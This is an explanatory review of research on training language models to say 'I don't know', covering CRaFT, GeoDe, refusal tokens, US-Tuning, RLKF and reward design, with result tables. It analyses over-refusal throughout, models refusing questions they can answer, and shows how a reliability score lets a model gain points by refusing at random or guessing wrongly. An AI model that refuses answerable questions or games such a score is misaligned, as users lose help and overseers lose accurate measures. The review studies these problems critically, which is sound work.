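Over-refusal is easy to reduce if wrong answers don't matter. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, trained models on 20,000 questions, some paired with their answers and the rest with "I don't know". As the share paired with answers rose, the models gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, so changing the share only moves a model along a trade-off. A remedy improves the trade-off if it yields more correct answers for the same number of wrong ones, or fewer wrong answers for the same number of correct ones.

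### Similar questions with opposite labels

Suppose a model guesses one obscure footballer's birthplace correctly and gets another's wrong. Its internal activations for the two questions may be nearly identical, yet it is trained to answer the first and refuse the second. Zhu and colleagues call this a *static conflict*. They matched each question labelled unknown with the known question whose activations were most similar, and counted a conflict if the cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way) exceeded 0.97. Conflicts were common across their models and datasets. A model that can't distinguish two questions has to treat them alike, and it will tend to refuse both because Zhu and colleagues train on four refusals for every answer.

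CRaFT considers the model's certainty as well as its correctness. On multiple-choice questions, certainty is the negative entropy of the probabilities of the four options. On open questions, it is the average similarity in meaning among ten sampled answers. CRaFT keeps the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown questions with the lowest, which reduces the number of conflicts.

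Zhu and colleagues also argue mathematically that similar activations produce similar certainty but not similar correctness. The argument fails for multiple-choice questions, because there they define correctness as the probability of the right option, which changes as smoothly with the activations as certainty does. A simpler explanation is that the filter keeps examples from opposite ends of the certainty scale. It also drops the questions the model gets confidently wrong, which probably include many of the errors that Cheang and colleagues found hardest to train a model to refuse.

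### Labels that go out of date

Developers label the questions before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. During training, the model may learn to answer a question labelled unknown while still being trained to refuse it. Zhu and colleagues call this a *dynamic conflict*. They look for it with a rehearsal, fine-tuning a copy of the model on 1,000 questions it already answers almost perfectly, then testing the copy again on the full training set.

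The original Llama 3 8B gave the right option a probability below 0.5 on 5,175 MMLU questions. After the rehearsal, that probability had risen on 69% of them. On TriviaQA, correctness rose on only 12% of such questions. A rise does not necessarily mean the model gained knowledge, since even a change from 0.10 to 0.12 counts. On the other 8,867 MMLU questions, the probability of the right option rose only 13% of the time, so some of the change may come from the model spreading its probability more evenly over the four options.

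The whole CRaFT procedure has five steps:

1. Score every training question for correctness and certainty.
2. Run the rehearsal on a copy of the model and score the questions again.
3. Treat questions above a correctness cutoff as known and those below it as unknown, but discard any unknown question whose correctness rose in the rehearsal.
4. Keep the most certain known questions and the least certain unknown ones, in a ratio of one to four.
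5. Fine-tune the original model on these examples, with "I don't know" as the answer to the unknown ones.

### Does CRaFT reduce over-refusal?

Zhu and colleagues score the results with a *truthful helpfulness score*. If a model gives c₀ correct and w₀ wrong answers per 100 questions before tuning, and c and w afterwards, the score simplifies to

THS = c − w · (c₀/w₀)

A model that refuses at random loses correct and wrong answers in proportion, so it scores zero. Llama 3 starts with 66.8 correct and 33.1 wrong answers on MMLU, so avoiding one wrong answer makes up for losing about two correct ones. The table gives correct and wrong answers per 100 questions. "Correctness only" is ordinary refusal tuning with replacement. The models did not train on ARC-c (school science) or Natural Questions.

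| Model and test | Before tuning | Correctness only | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 45.6 / 52.8 | 44.5 / 39.6 | 43.9 / 36.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, ARC-c | 53.9 / 46.0 | 55.8 / 38.1 | 54.7 / 35.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 54.0 / 46.0 | 41.3 / 18.3 | 38.5 / 12.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 29.3 / 70.7 | 16.2 / 27.6 | 15.8 / 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 |
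| Llama 3 8B, ARC-c | 80.6 / 19.5 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

CRaFT has the higher THS in all eight rows, but in seven of them it gives fewer correct answers than the method it is meant to improve on. It never gives both more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Although CRaFT was designed to reduce over-refusal, it mostly made the models refuse more. With Llama 3 on MMLU, for example, refusals rise from about 15 per 100 questions to 37.

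CRaFT's extra refusals were better targeted than random ones. If the correctness-only Llama 3 refused more MMLU questions at random until it also gave 53.3 correct answers, it would still give 18 wrong ones, against 9.6 for CRaFT. A fairer test would have it refuse the questions it was least confident about, but Zhu and colleagues did not run one. CRaFT clearly makes the model more cautious and probably improves the trade-off between correct and wrong answers on MMLU, but the results don't prove that improvement.

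Much over-refusal remains after CRaFT. Llama 3 answers 43.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly, down from 66.8% before tuning. On Natural Questions, the tuned model's THS is 0.4, barely better than refusing at random, while prompting the untuned model to say "I don't know" scores 5.0. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* still used the method in 2026 to train knowledge refusals in three model families.

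### Lucky guesses and formatting slips

Labelling errors in the training data contribute directly to over-refusal. When the model answers a question correctly but in an unexpected format, the question goes into the unknown set, and the model is then trained to refuse something it knows. Lucky guesses cause the opposite error, putting unknown questions in the known set.

An and colleagues try to remove these examples with a method called GeoDe. They first ask the model 10,000 TriviaQA questions and mark each answer right or wrong. They then train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations x and separates the two groups with a flat boundary. The signed distance of a question from this boundary is

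d(x) = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖

where w and b are the numbers the probe learns. A large positive distance means that the question looks clearly known, and a large negative one that it looks clearly unknown. For the tenth of questions nearest the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, close to chance. GeoDe measures the distance for the remaining 78,000 or so training questions and keeps the 25% farthest from the boundary. The probe's verdict decides which of these keep their answers and which become refusals. In one version the probe reads activations at the end of the question, and in the other at the end of the model's answer.

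The main score is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering known questions correctly and one for refusing unknown ones. The table shows how this score changed with the choice of training examples for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, using the version that reads the question.

| Training examples | Score |
|---|---|
| Random selection, labelled by one answer each | 75.0 |
| Farthest 12.5% from the boundary | 73.4 |
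| Farthest 25% | 77.6 |
| Farthest 50% | 75.6 |
| Middle 25% | 74.6 |
| Nearest 25% | 73.2 |
| Questions answered all right or all wrong in ten attempts | 76.2 |

Distance from the boundary has a small effect. Training on the nearest quarter of examples, which have the least reliable labels, scores only 4.4 points lower than training on the farthest quarter. This suggests that label noise is a minor cause of the problem. The gain over random selection also depends heavily on the cutoff. Keeping half the examples gives an advantage of 0.6 points, and keeping an eighth gives none. An and colleagues describe filtering by ten attempts as inferior to GeoDe, but it scored higher on TriviaQA than the version of GeoDe that reads the answer (75.6). GeoDe's practical advantage is that it doesn't require sampling ten answers to every question.

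The version that reads the question beat R-Tuning on the main score in all eight comparisons (two models on four datasets) and raised both F1 scores in six of them. This is encouraging but does not show whether the trade-off moved, because both F1 scores can also rise when a model that refused far too often refuses less.

Better evidence comes from a test in which the model read relevant passages mixed with distracting ones, for which An and colleagues report correct and wrong answers separately. R-Tuning gave 50.4 correct and 15.3 wrong answers per 100 questions. GeoDe, when reading the answer, gave 53.4 and 13.0, which improved the trade-off between them. Without the distracting passages, GeoDe gave fewer wrong answers than R-Tuning (9.2 against 11.8) but also fewer correct ones (55.8 against 61.0), so it was more cautious without improving the trade-off. An and colleagues tested models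 of up to 8 billion parameters and acknowledge that over-refusal remains an open problem.

### What ten attempts leave out

Sampling ten answers removes much of the luck, but Li, He and colleagues argue in *From Sampling to Cognition* (AAAI conference on AI, 2026) that the share of correct answers still does not capture differences in confidence. Ten identical wrong answers and ten different wrong answers both score zero, but only the different ones suggest guessing. Even when some answers are correct, the wrong ones can agree or disagree with one another.

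Their alternative measure takes this into account. Let a be the share of correct answers, r the share of refusals, N the number of attempts, and E the entropy of the wrong answers after grouping those that mean the same thing. The confidence C is

C = λ(1 − r)(1 − E/ln N) if no answer is correct

C = a + λ(1 − a) · E/ln N otherwise

In the second formula, E counts refusals as one more kind of wrong answer. The weight λ is 0.25. The table applies the formulas to the earlier question about where Blaine Willenborg was born.

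| Ten answers | Share correct | C |
|---|---|---|
| New York ten times | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ten different wrong cities | 0 | 0 |
| Miami seven times, New York three times | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Miami seven times, three different wrong cities | 0.7 | 0.74 |

In the top row, the model is always wrong, yet its target confidence is higher than when it is guessing. This is a problem for using C to decide when to refuse, because C measures how strongly a model believes its answer, while the decision should depend on how likely the answer is to be right.

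Li, He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to state a confidence from 0 to 10 that matched C. On TriviaQA and a set of common-sense questions, Llama's average AUROC was 64.2%, compared with 61.4% when the target was simply the share of correct answers. Mistral's was 72.7%, compared with 70.2%. On four datasets not used in training, the new target did better in seven of eight comparisons. AUROC doesn't depend on where a developer sets the threshold for refusing, so these results show a small improvement in the trade-off itself.

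After training, the models were still far too confident on some questions. Where all ten original attempts had failed with widely scattered answers, the target confidence was below 0.5 out of 10, but the models stated 5.4 on average. The researchers trained the models to report confidence, not to refuse, so the effect on over-refusal is untested.

### Setting the refusal rate after training

Developers who want a different refusal rate usually have to change the training mix and train again. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by adding two special tokens to the model's vocabulary. In the training data, refusals begin with a "refuse" token and all other responses begin with a "respond" token, so the model learns to produce one of them first. At test time, the operator chooses a threshold T between 0 and 1, and the software inserts the refuse token whenever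 its probability exceeds T.

In one example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". With a low threshold, the model begins with the refuse token and explains that H. G. Wells wrote the book. With a high threshold, it begins with the respond token and says that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on ordinary conversations mixed with CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply fulfil. Only some of these requests concern missing knowledge; others are unsafe, incomplete or treat the model as a person. The training data also included about 1,000 *contrast* examples, which resemble the requests to refuse but deserve an answer. The test contained another 379 contrast examples, and any refusal of these is unnecessary.

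| Training data | F1 for refusals | Contrast questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 0.900 | 31.8% |
| Refusals and contrast examples | 0.918 | 18.2% |
| Refusals, contrast examples and tokens | 0.940 | 13.3% |

Even before anyone set a threshold, training with the tokens made the model refuse more of the requests it should refuse, in all five categories, and fewer of the contrast questions. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 increased justified refusals again, but it also raised the share of contrast questions refused to 22.8%.

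Operators have finer control if each category has its own refuse token. Setting T to 0.1 for only the two weakest categories raised the refusal rate from 85% to 90% in one and from 86% to 94% in the other. The share of contrast questions refused rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

When Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about events after its training data ended, refusals spread to other subjects, and the model refused about 15% of TriviaQA questions, up from almost none. Adding an equal number of contrast examples, which were answerable questions about dated events, prevented this. However, these experiments labelled questions by type, not by whether the model knew the answer. A refuse token trained on known and unknown questions would inherit every labelling error described above, and adjusting the threshold wouldn't correct them.

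### Restoring obedience to the instruction

Some refusals depend on an instruction in the prompt, so *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* recommends that developers keep such an instruction in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. This works only if the model follows the instruction.

Li, Tang and Yang (2024), in *Know the Unknown*, found that fine-tuning can weaken this obedience, and designed a two-stage method called US-Tuning to restore it. Each of their questions comes with a passage, and "unknown" means that the passage lacks the answer. For example, a question about the 1905 theory of the photoelectric effect might come with a passage about the effect's discovery in 1887. They prompt the model to reply "Not Provided" if the passage is insufficient.

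In the first stage, the model learns only to label passages "Sufficient" or "Insufficient". This made the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model much better at declining to answer, but the model also began to decline questions whose answers were in the passages it was given. Further training on 300 ordinary reading questions reversed this problem, as the table shows.

| Llama 2 7B | Known questions answered correctly | Unknown questions declined |
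|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 79.3% | 58.3% |
| After stage one | 52.4% | 84.4% |
| Stage one, then ordinary questions | 77.0% | 20.9% |
| Stage one, then stage two | 79.7% | 93.0% |

All the ordinary questions had answers in their passages, so the instruction to reply "Not Provided" never affected the correct response. Li, Tang and Yang argue that the model therefore learned to ignore the instruction. Their second stage uses 300 questions from the same source, but adds instructions that do affect the response, such as a required tense, length or format. GPT-4 writes an answer, checks it against every instruction and tries again until the answer satisfies them all. The smaller model then trains on the record of this process. All 300 questions are answerable, so the improvement on unknown questions must come from following instructions better.

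For Llama 2, this improved both sides of the trade-off. The tuned model answered more known questions correctly and declined more unknown ones than the untuned model. It also declined more known questions (18.9% against 12.2%), but these extra refusals replaced wrong answers, which fell from 8.5% to 1.4%. All nine models in the study declined a larger share of unknown questions after tuning, while accuracy on known questions held or improved in six and fell in three. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 mainly became more cautious. It declined 79.9% of unknown questions, up from 57.4%, but its accuracy on known questions fell from 94.2% to 84.7%, the largest loss among the nine models.

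The gains carry over only partly to facts stored in the model's parameters. On ParaRel questions, which come without a passage, US-Tuning raised Llama 2's average precision from 43.4% to 54.7%, compared with 69.5% for R-Tuning.

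## How does reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback work?

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, so unlike supervised tuning it can penalise a needless refusal. Ordinary preference data is a poor source of these scores because annotators' choices are the same for every model, so they can't show which questions a particular model should refuse. *Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback* (RLKF), which Xu and colleagues published in March 2024, therefore adds *knowledge feedback*, a training signal computed from whether the model can answer the question.

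RLKF follows the same stages as reinforcement learning from human feedback but changes the preference pairs. Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) had used the same name two months earlier, in *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, for a related method that builds the pairs differently.

### Building the preference pairs

Xu and colleagues want the reward model's score s(x, y) for a response y to a question x to follow a fixed order:

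s(x, correct answer) > s(x, refusal) > s(x, wrong answer)

The model answers each question N times, and its answers are marked against a key, which a calculator supplies for arithmetic. The number of correct answers determines what kind of pair the question produces. The table shows invented results for three questions from the paper's prompts, assuming ten attempts at each.

| Correct attempts | Question | Preferred response | Rejected response |
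|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 2890 / 85 | 34 | A refusal |
| One to nine | 7519 − 79935 | −72416 | A wrong answer |
| None | 3075 × 8611 | A refusal | A wrong answer |

Xu and colleagues wrote the refusals and had ChatGPT produce variants, rather than taking them from the model being trained. A typical refusal thanks the user, mentions limited computational ability and recommends a calculator.

The pair in the middle row contains no refusal. A question the model gets right once in ten attempts produces the same kind of pair as one it gets right nine times, and neither pair indicates whether refusing would be better than guessing. The reward model has to learn this from questions the model always or never gets right, even though the decision to refuse is hardest on the questions in between.

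Liang and colleagues do rank refusals on these questions, placing them below the most factual answer and above the least factual one. This gives the reward model more to learn from, but the ranking is the same whether the language model succeeds one time in ten or nine times in ten. Their labels are also weak because software scores every sampled answer and counts it as correct if it scores above the median, so about half of any model's answers count as correct however much the model knows. For five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the share of questions labelled known was between 45% and 52%.

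Xu and colleagues use a second rule for questions without an answer key. They count how many samples give the most common answer and compare this count with a threshold of half the total number of samples, rounded up. If the count is above the threshold, the training pair ranks an answer over a refusal, and if it is below, the pair ranks a refusal over an answer. With ten samples, six matching answers favour answering, four favour refusing, and exactly five produce no pair.

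This rule produces some bad labels, both when the model repeats an error in every sample and when it makes the error in only some of them. The answer for the pair is chosen at random from the samples, so if seven samples agree and three do not, there is a 30% chance that the pair ranks one of those three above a refusal.

### Training the reward model

Xu and colleagues start the reward model as a copy of the language model that RLKF will train, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Liang and colleagues also start from a copy, and argue that this gives the reward model access to the same internal knowledge. Xu and colleagues first train the reward model on general preferences for helpful responses, then make two passes over the new pairs, using the standard loss for reward models.

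The new pairs come from 10,000 arithmetic questions, which have an answer key, and 2,000 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The researchers ignored the GSM8K answer key when building these pairs. To test the reward model, they used the answer keys to build more pairs from both sources and counted how often it scored the preferred response higher. Random guessing would give 50%. "Mixed" questions are those the language model sometimes gets right.

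| Reward model's training data | Arithmetic: known | Arithmetic: unknown | Arithmetic: mixed | GSM8K: known | GSM8K: unknown | GSM8K: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 73.9% | 49.9% | 55.5% | 95.0% | 27.3% | 73.0% |
| Plus GSM8K pairs | 60.7% | 41.5% | 50.8% | 42.9% | 56.3% | 52.0% |
| Plus arithmetic pairs | 90.3% | 83.0% | 78.5% | 91.6% | 41.6% | 71.2% |
| Plus both | 88.4% | 84.7% | 76.4% | 70.6% | 64.9% | 69.1% |

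On arithmetic, the reward model trained only on helpfulness pairs was no better than chance at preferring refusals to wrong answers on unknown questions. Adding the new pairs to its training raised its accuracy to 84.7%. It also became better at preferring correct answers to refusals on known questions.

On GSM8K, the original reward model scored a wrong answer above a refusal on nearly three-quarters of unknown questions, and the final one did so on about a third. But the share of known questions on which it scored a refusal above a correct answer rose from 5% to 29%. PPO trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, so the reward itself can cause over-refusal.

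Mixed questions remained the hardest on arithmetic, even with refusals included in the ranking. They were also the hardest for Liang and colleagues' reward models, which ranked 58% to 78% of mixed pairs correctly, compared with 82% to 89% of pairs for unknown questions.

### Adjusting the language model

In the last stage, the language model answers training questions and PPO adjusts its parameters to maximise

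E[ R(g|p) − β · D_KL(π_θ(g|p) ‖ π₀(g|p)) ]

Here p is a question, g is the model's response, and R is the reward model's score. The second term measures how far the model being trained, π_θ, has moved from the original, π₀. Suppose the original model refused a question 10% of the time and the new one refuses it 60% of the time. If we count only whether the model refuses, the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9), or 0.75. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.075, so the change is worthwhile only if the additional refusals raise the reward model's score by more than that.

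PPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces, so a model that never refuses will never be rewarded for refusing. The Llama 2 chat model already declines many mathematics questions when the prompt urges caution. As a more general remedy, Liang and colleagues include the first few words of the preferred response in some of the training prompts, so that the model only has to finish a refusal that has already been started.

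Xu and colleagues made one pass over 3,000 new arithmetic questions and 1,000 from GSM8K. They did not tune the settings of this stage extensively and acknowledge that performance may have fluctuated as a result. The training did little damage to performance on other tasks, with the model's average MMLU score falling from 46.5% to 46.2%.

### The reliability score

To compare methods, Xu and colleagues combine truthfulness and accuracy into a *reliability score*:

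reliability(α) = α · truthfulness + (1 − α) · accuracy

This score equals accuracy plus α times the refusal rate, so a correct answer earns one point, a refusal earns α and a wrong answer earns nothing. A user who strongly wants to avoid errors would choose a high α.

For their main score, Xu and colleagues set α equal to the model's own answer rate. The more a model refuses, the less each refusal counts, which is meant to discourage both reckless answering and excessive caution. On arithmetic, RLKF had a precision of 72.8%, an accuracy of 31.9% and a truthfulness of 88.1%. Its answer rate was therefore 31.9/72.8, or 43.8%, and its score was 0.438 × 88.1 + 0.562 × 31.9, or 56.5.

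Since the refusal rate is 1 − a, the formula simplifies to

reliability = accuracy + a(1 − a)

The second term depends only on how often the model answers, and it peaks at 25 points when the model refuses exactly half the questions. A model can therefore easily raise its score without knowing which questions it can answer correctly. A model that answers everything and gets 40% right scores 40. If it refuses 30% of questions at random, its accuracy falls to 28%, but it gains 21 points from the second term and scores 49.

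A model that answers fewer than half the questions can even raise its score by replacing refusals with wrong answers. If the RLKF model replaced six refusals per 100 arithmetic questions with wrong answers, its score would rise from 56.5 to 56.9. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, reject the score because it encourages hallucination in this way. Others have adopted it, including *Towards Reliable Large Audio Language Model* (2025), which applies it to models that process sound and proposes a further index. The numbers of correct and wrong answers are a safer guide, and readers can calculate them from the published figures.

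### Results on arithmetic and word problems

Xu and colleagues tested the trained model mainly on mathematics, where answers are easy to mark. They used the word problems of GSM8K and 1,000 generated arithmetic questions, which covered the four basic operations on numbers of up to five digits. The table gives correct and wrong answers per 100 questions, followed by the reliability score. The remaining responses are refusals.

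| Method | Arithmetic: correct / wrong | Score | GSM8K: correct / wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 36.1 / 59.4 | 40.4 | 24.6 / 73.8 | 26.2 |
| Cautious system prompt | 24.1 / 31.0 | 48.8 | 10.4 / 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 37.3 / 54.6 | 44.7 | 8.0 / 34.5 | 32.4 |
| PPO with fixed rewards | 27.6 / 32.4 | 51.6 | 8.6 / 40.4 | 33.6 |
| PPO with helpfulness reward | 27.4 / 40.9 | 49.1 | 17.4 / 57.1 | 36.4 |
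| RLKF | 31.9 / 11.9 | 56.5 | 17.0 / 40.4 | 41.5 |
| Supervised tuning | 52.4 / 37.8 | 61.2 | 4.7 / 15.5 | 20.8 |
| Agreement among samples | 37.9 / 20.1 | 62.3 | 20.1 / 22.9 | 44.6 |

The cautious system prompt, Meta's default for Llama 2, tells the model not to share false information if it doesn't know the answer. The ten examples consist of five correct answers and five refusals. The fixed rewards are 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The helpfulness reward comes from a reward model that wasn't trained on the new pairs.

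On arithmetic, RLKF gave more correct answers than the cautious prompt and well under half as many wrong ones. Compared with no system prompt, it gave about four fewer correct answers and about 47 fewer wrong ones. This large improvement in the trade-off does not depend on the reliability score.

The GSM8K result is much weaker. The RLKF model gave more correct answers than the model with the cautious prompt but also more wrong ones, so its truthfulness was lower, at 59.6% compared with 64.3%. Its precision was 29.6%, compared with 25.0% for the model that had no system prompt and answered nearly everything. This means its refusals were somewhat better than random, but about seven in ten of the answers it gave were still wrong.

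RLKF also beat PPO with fixed rewards on both tests, even though the fixed rewards use the answer key directly and the learned reward model makes mistakes. However, RLKF had more information, because its reward model had learned from 10,000 additional arithmetic questions and from GSM8K, while the fixed-reward version trained only on the arithmetic questions set aside for PPO.

An appendix breaks down the arithmetic results by operation. Refusals here are the difference between truthfulness and accuracy.

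| Operation | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 72.8 | 22.8 | 4.4 |
| Subtraction | 28.3 | 14.3 | 57.4 |
| Division | 18.6 | 8.7 | 72.7 |
| Multiplication | 8.4 | 1.7 | 89.9 |

The model refused almost no additions and nearly all multiplications. The size of the numbers made less difference. The model refused 48% of questions with one- or two-digit numbers and 62% of those with three- to five-digit numbers. Most models of this size can't multiply large numbers, so many of these refusals were surely justified. But a model could produce much of this pattern by learning which operations to refuse, without learning anything about individual questions. The model answered almost all the addition questions, and more than one in five of those answers were wrong.

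### Comparison with supervised tuning

For supervised tuning, Xu and colleagues trained the same Llama 2 model on the preferred response from each of the 10,000 arithmetic pairs. That response was a correct answer whenever at least one attempt had succeeded, so the model learned arithmetic from its own best attempts. Its accuracy rose to 52.4%, from 36.1% without a system prompt. It refused only about 10% of questions and gave three times as many wrong answers as the RLKF model. Its higher reliability score (61.2, against 56.5 for RLKF) therefore reflects better arithmetic more than better judgement about when to refuse.

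On GSM8K, the same supervised model refused 80% of questions and its score fell to 20.8, about half of RLKF's 41.5. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and conclude that RLKF generalises better, but they had trained the supervised model only on arithmetic, while RLKF's reward model training and PPO stage both included GSM8K questions without answers. GSM8K was therefore out of distribution only for the supervised model. The researchers could have labelled the GSM8K questions by agreement and trained the supervised model on them too.

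The score also exaggerates the gap. On GSM8K, it counts each RLKF refusal as 0.57 of a correct answer but each refusal by the supervised model as only 0.20. If both models' refusals counted the same, supervised tuning would score higher whenever a refusal was worth more than a third of a correct answer. Precision is better evidence for RLKF. Supervised tuning reached a precision of 23.2%, slightly below that of the untuned model, which answered almost everything. The supervised model's many refusals were therefore no better than random.

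Xu and colleagues also applied RLKF after supervised tuning. The resulting model gave 33.1 correct and 11.8 wrong answers per 100 arithmetic questions, nearly the same as with RLKF alone. Most of the extra correct answers from supervised tuning had disappeared.

An and Xu ran a fairer comparison. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on simple factual questions from ParaRel, then tested them on three datasets not used in training. Two of their methods used the same training data, in which questions were labelled by how much the model's sampled answers differed in meaning. These methods differed only in how the model learned from the data. One used supervised tuning to imitate the labelled responses, and the other used GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each response with others sampled for the same question. The table reports the combined F1 score used in the GeoDe experiments, with supervised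 tuning first.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (same kind as training) | 76.6 / 73.9 | 76.5 / 79.0 |
| TriviaQA | 47.7 / 65.0 | 45.4 / 72.0 |
| Natural Questions | 40.0 / 49.5 | 47.2 / 55.3 |
| SciQ (school science) | 31.0 / 57.0 | 54.0 / 61.0 |

Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning performed similarly on questions like those in training, but reinforcement learning did better in all six out-of-distribution comparisons. Supervised tuning failed mainly because the model refused too many questions. On TriviaQA, Llama 3's accuracy was 68.4% before training, 24.0% after supervised tuning and 47.3% after reinforcement learning. These results on factual questions support Xu and colleagues' general claim, but accuracy after reinforcement learning was still 21 points lower than before training, which shows that the method does not eliminate over-refusal.

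An and Xu's own method lost less accuracy. They sample ten answers to each question and group those that mean the same thing. The model earns a reward for calling an answer "sure" if the answer's group contains at least five of the ten, or "unsure" if it contains fewer. Correct answers earn a separate reward. The method keeps the threshold of one half but scores each answer individually, so a model can be rewarded for calling an unusual answer "unsure" even if it usually gets the question right. With this method, Llama 3's accuracy on TriviaQA was 61.7% and its combined score was 70.8.

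Supervised tuning can also produce too few refusals. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained a search agent, a model that looks up information before answering, on examples that included refusals. When the share of refusals in the training examples rose from 10% to 30%, the agent's refusal rate stayed between about 11% and 13%, while its accuracy fell from 52.5% to 50.5%.

### Comparison with agreement and other confidence signals

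A developer can also leave the model unchanged and check its confidence each time a user asks a question. In the strongest version that Xu and colleagues tested, the Llama 2 model answers each question five times, and the system refuses if too few answers agree. ChatGPT extracts the final answer from each response, bringing the total to ten model calls per question, compared with one for RLKF.

Agreement requires repeated sampling, but on GSM8K it gave more correct answers than RLKF (20.1 compared with 17.0 per 100 questions) and fewer wrong ones (22.9 compared with 40.4). RLKF's labels for GSM8K also came from agreement, so it was in effect learning to predict in one attempt what repeated sampling would show, and performance dropped considerably in the process. By contrast, R-Tuning-U, which relies on a similar signal, outperformed its own sampling baseline.

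The arithmetic result is less clear. Agreement scored 62.3 and RLKF scored 56.5. Per 100 questions, agreement gave six more correct answers but also eight more wrong ones. RLKF is better if a refusal is worth more than about 0.42 of a correct answer.

Thresholds were hard to set for methods that need only one answer. Xu and colleagues chose a cutoff for token probability using 100 arithmetic questions, and it worked tolerably on arithmetic, with a score of 52.3. On GSM8K, the same cutoff led the model to refuse only about 1% of questions. A cutoff chosen for GSM8K gave 13.9 correct and 27.8 wrong answers, a precision of 33.3%. This was slightly better than RLKF's 29.6%, but the model answered fewer questions correctly. Asking the model to state its confidence did worse than RLKF on both tests, with reliability scores between 11 and 39.

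RLKF's practical advantage is that the trained model writes the refusal itself, so a developer doesn't need to set a cutoff or make extra calls. On the word problems, however, a developer able to sample repeatedly would have done better by using agreement among the sampled answers.

### Comparison with the GPT models of 2024

Xu and colleagues gave the same arithmetic questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4o, OpenAI's main models at the time.

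| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B with RLKF | 31.9 | 11.9 | 56.2 | 56.5 |
| ChatGPT | 74.2 | 25.0 | 0.8 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 82.4 |

The small Llama model gave fewer wrong answers than either, but only because it refused more than half the questions. GPT-4o gave two and a half times as many correct answers. It was clearly weak on multiplication, where it refused nothing and got 49.8% right and the rest wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that general preference data contains too few suitable refusals, and that developers who build pairs from a model's own responses will rarely find any.

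The RLKF model's multiplication score of 47.8, close to GPT-4o's 49.8, appears to use its answer rate across all operations, 44%. The model answered only about 10% of multiplication questions, and with that rate the formula gives 17.5.

Both GPT models are long out of date, so their results are a poor guide to current assistants. Later evidence suggests that general progress alone does not fix the problem. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that neither larger size, more reinforcement learning, nor stronger reasoning consistently made models better at declining unanswerable questions. With dedicated training, however, a model of 3 billion parameters matched or beat much larger ones. These tests used questions that nobody could answer as posed, rather than questions beyond one model's knowledge.

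## Which rewards make a model refuse at the right time?

RLKF trains a reward model to judge refusals, and its mistakes can make the language model refuse too often. Most schemes published since 2025 do not use a learned reward model. Their designers assign points to each outcome, and a program or another language model grades each response. The points determine how confident a model should be before it answers.

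### The break-even point

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns r and a wrong answer loses L. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is more than r when

p > (r + L) / (1 + L)

| Refusal reward r | Penalty L | Answer when p exceeds | At p = 0.6, answering earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6, so guess |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.2, so answer |
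| 0 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.6, so refuse |

The first row matches the benchmark scoring that encourages guessing. In the other two rows, a 60% chance of being right justifies answering under one penalty but not the other.

The threshold for refusing depends only on the relative spacing of the rewards for a correct answer, a refusal and a wrong answer. Adding the same amount to all three, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the threshold unchanged. A scheme that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else therefore encourages guessing just as much as one that gives 1 and 0. Similarly, rewards of 1, 0.5 and −1 set the same threshold as 1, 0 and −3, because subtracting 0.5 from each of the first three and doubling the results gives the second three.

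### Two tests of the rule

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the rewards in the second row of the table: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and the similar MuSiQue. The table gives the average number of correct and wrong answers per 100 questions when the models had no documents to consult.

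| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 53.1 | 22.7 / 61.4 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 | 9.8 / 11.3 |
| +1 correct, −1 otherwise | 36.7 / 63.3 | 28.6 / 70.6 |
| +1 correct, 0 refusal, −1 wrong | 31.0 / 20.5 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

The two-valued reward almost eliminated refusals, as the rule predicts. With the three-valued reward, Llama gave only about one fewer correct answer per 100 questions and 33 fewer wrong ones. Qwen gave four fewer correct answers and 49 fewer wrong ones.

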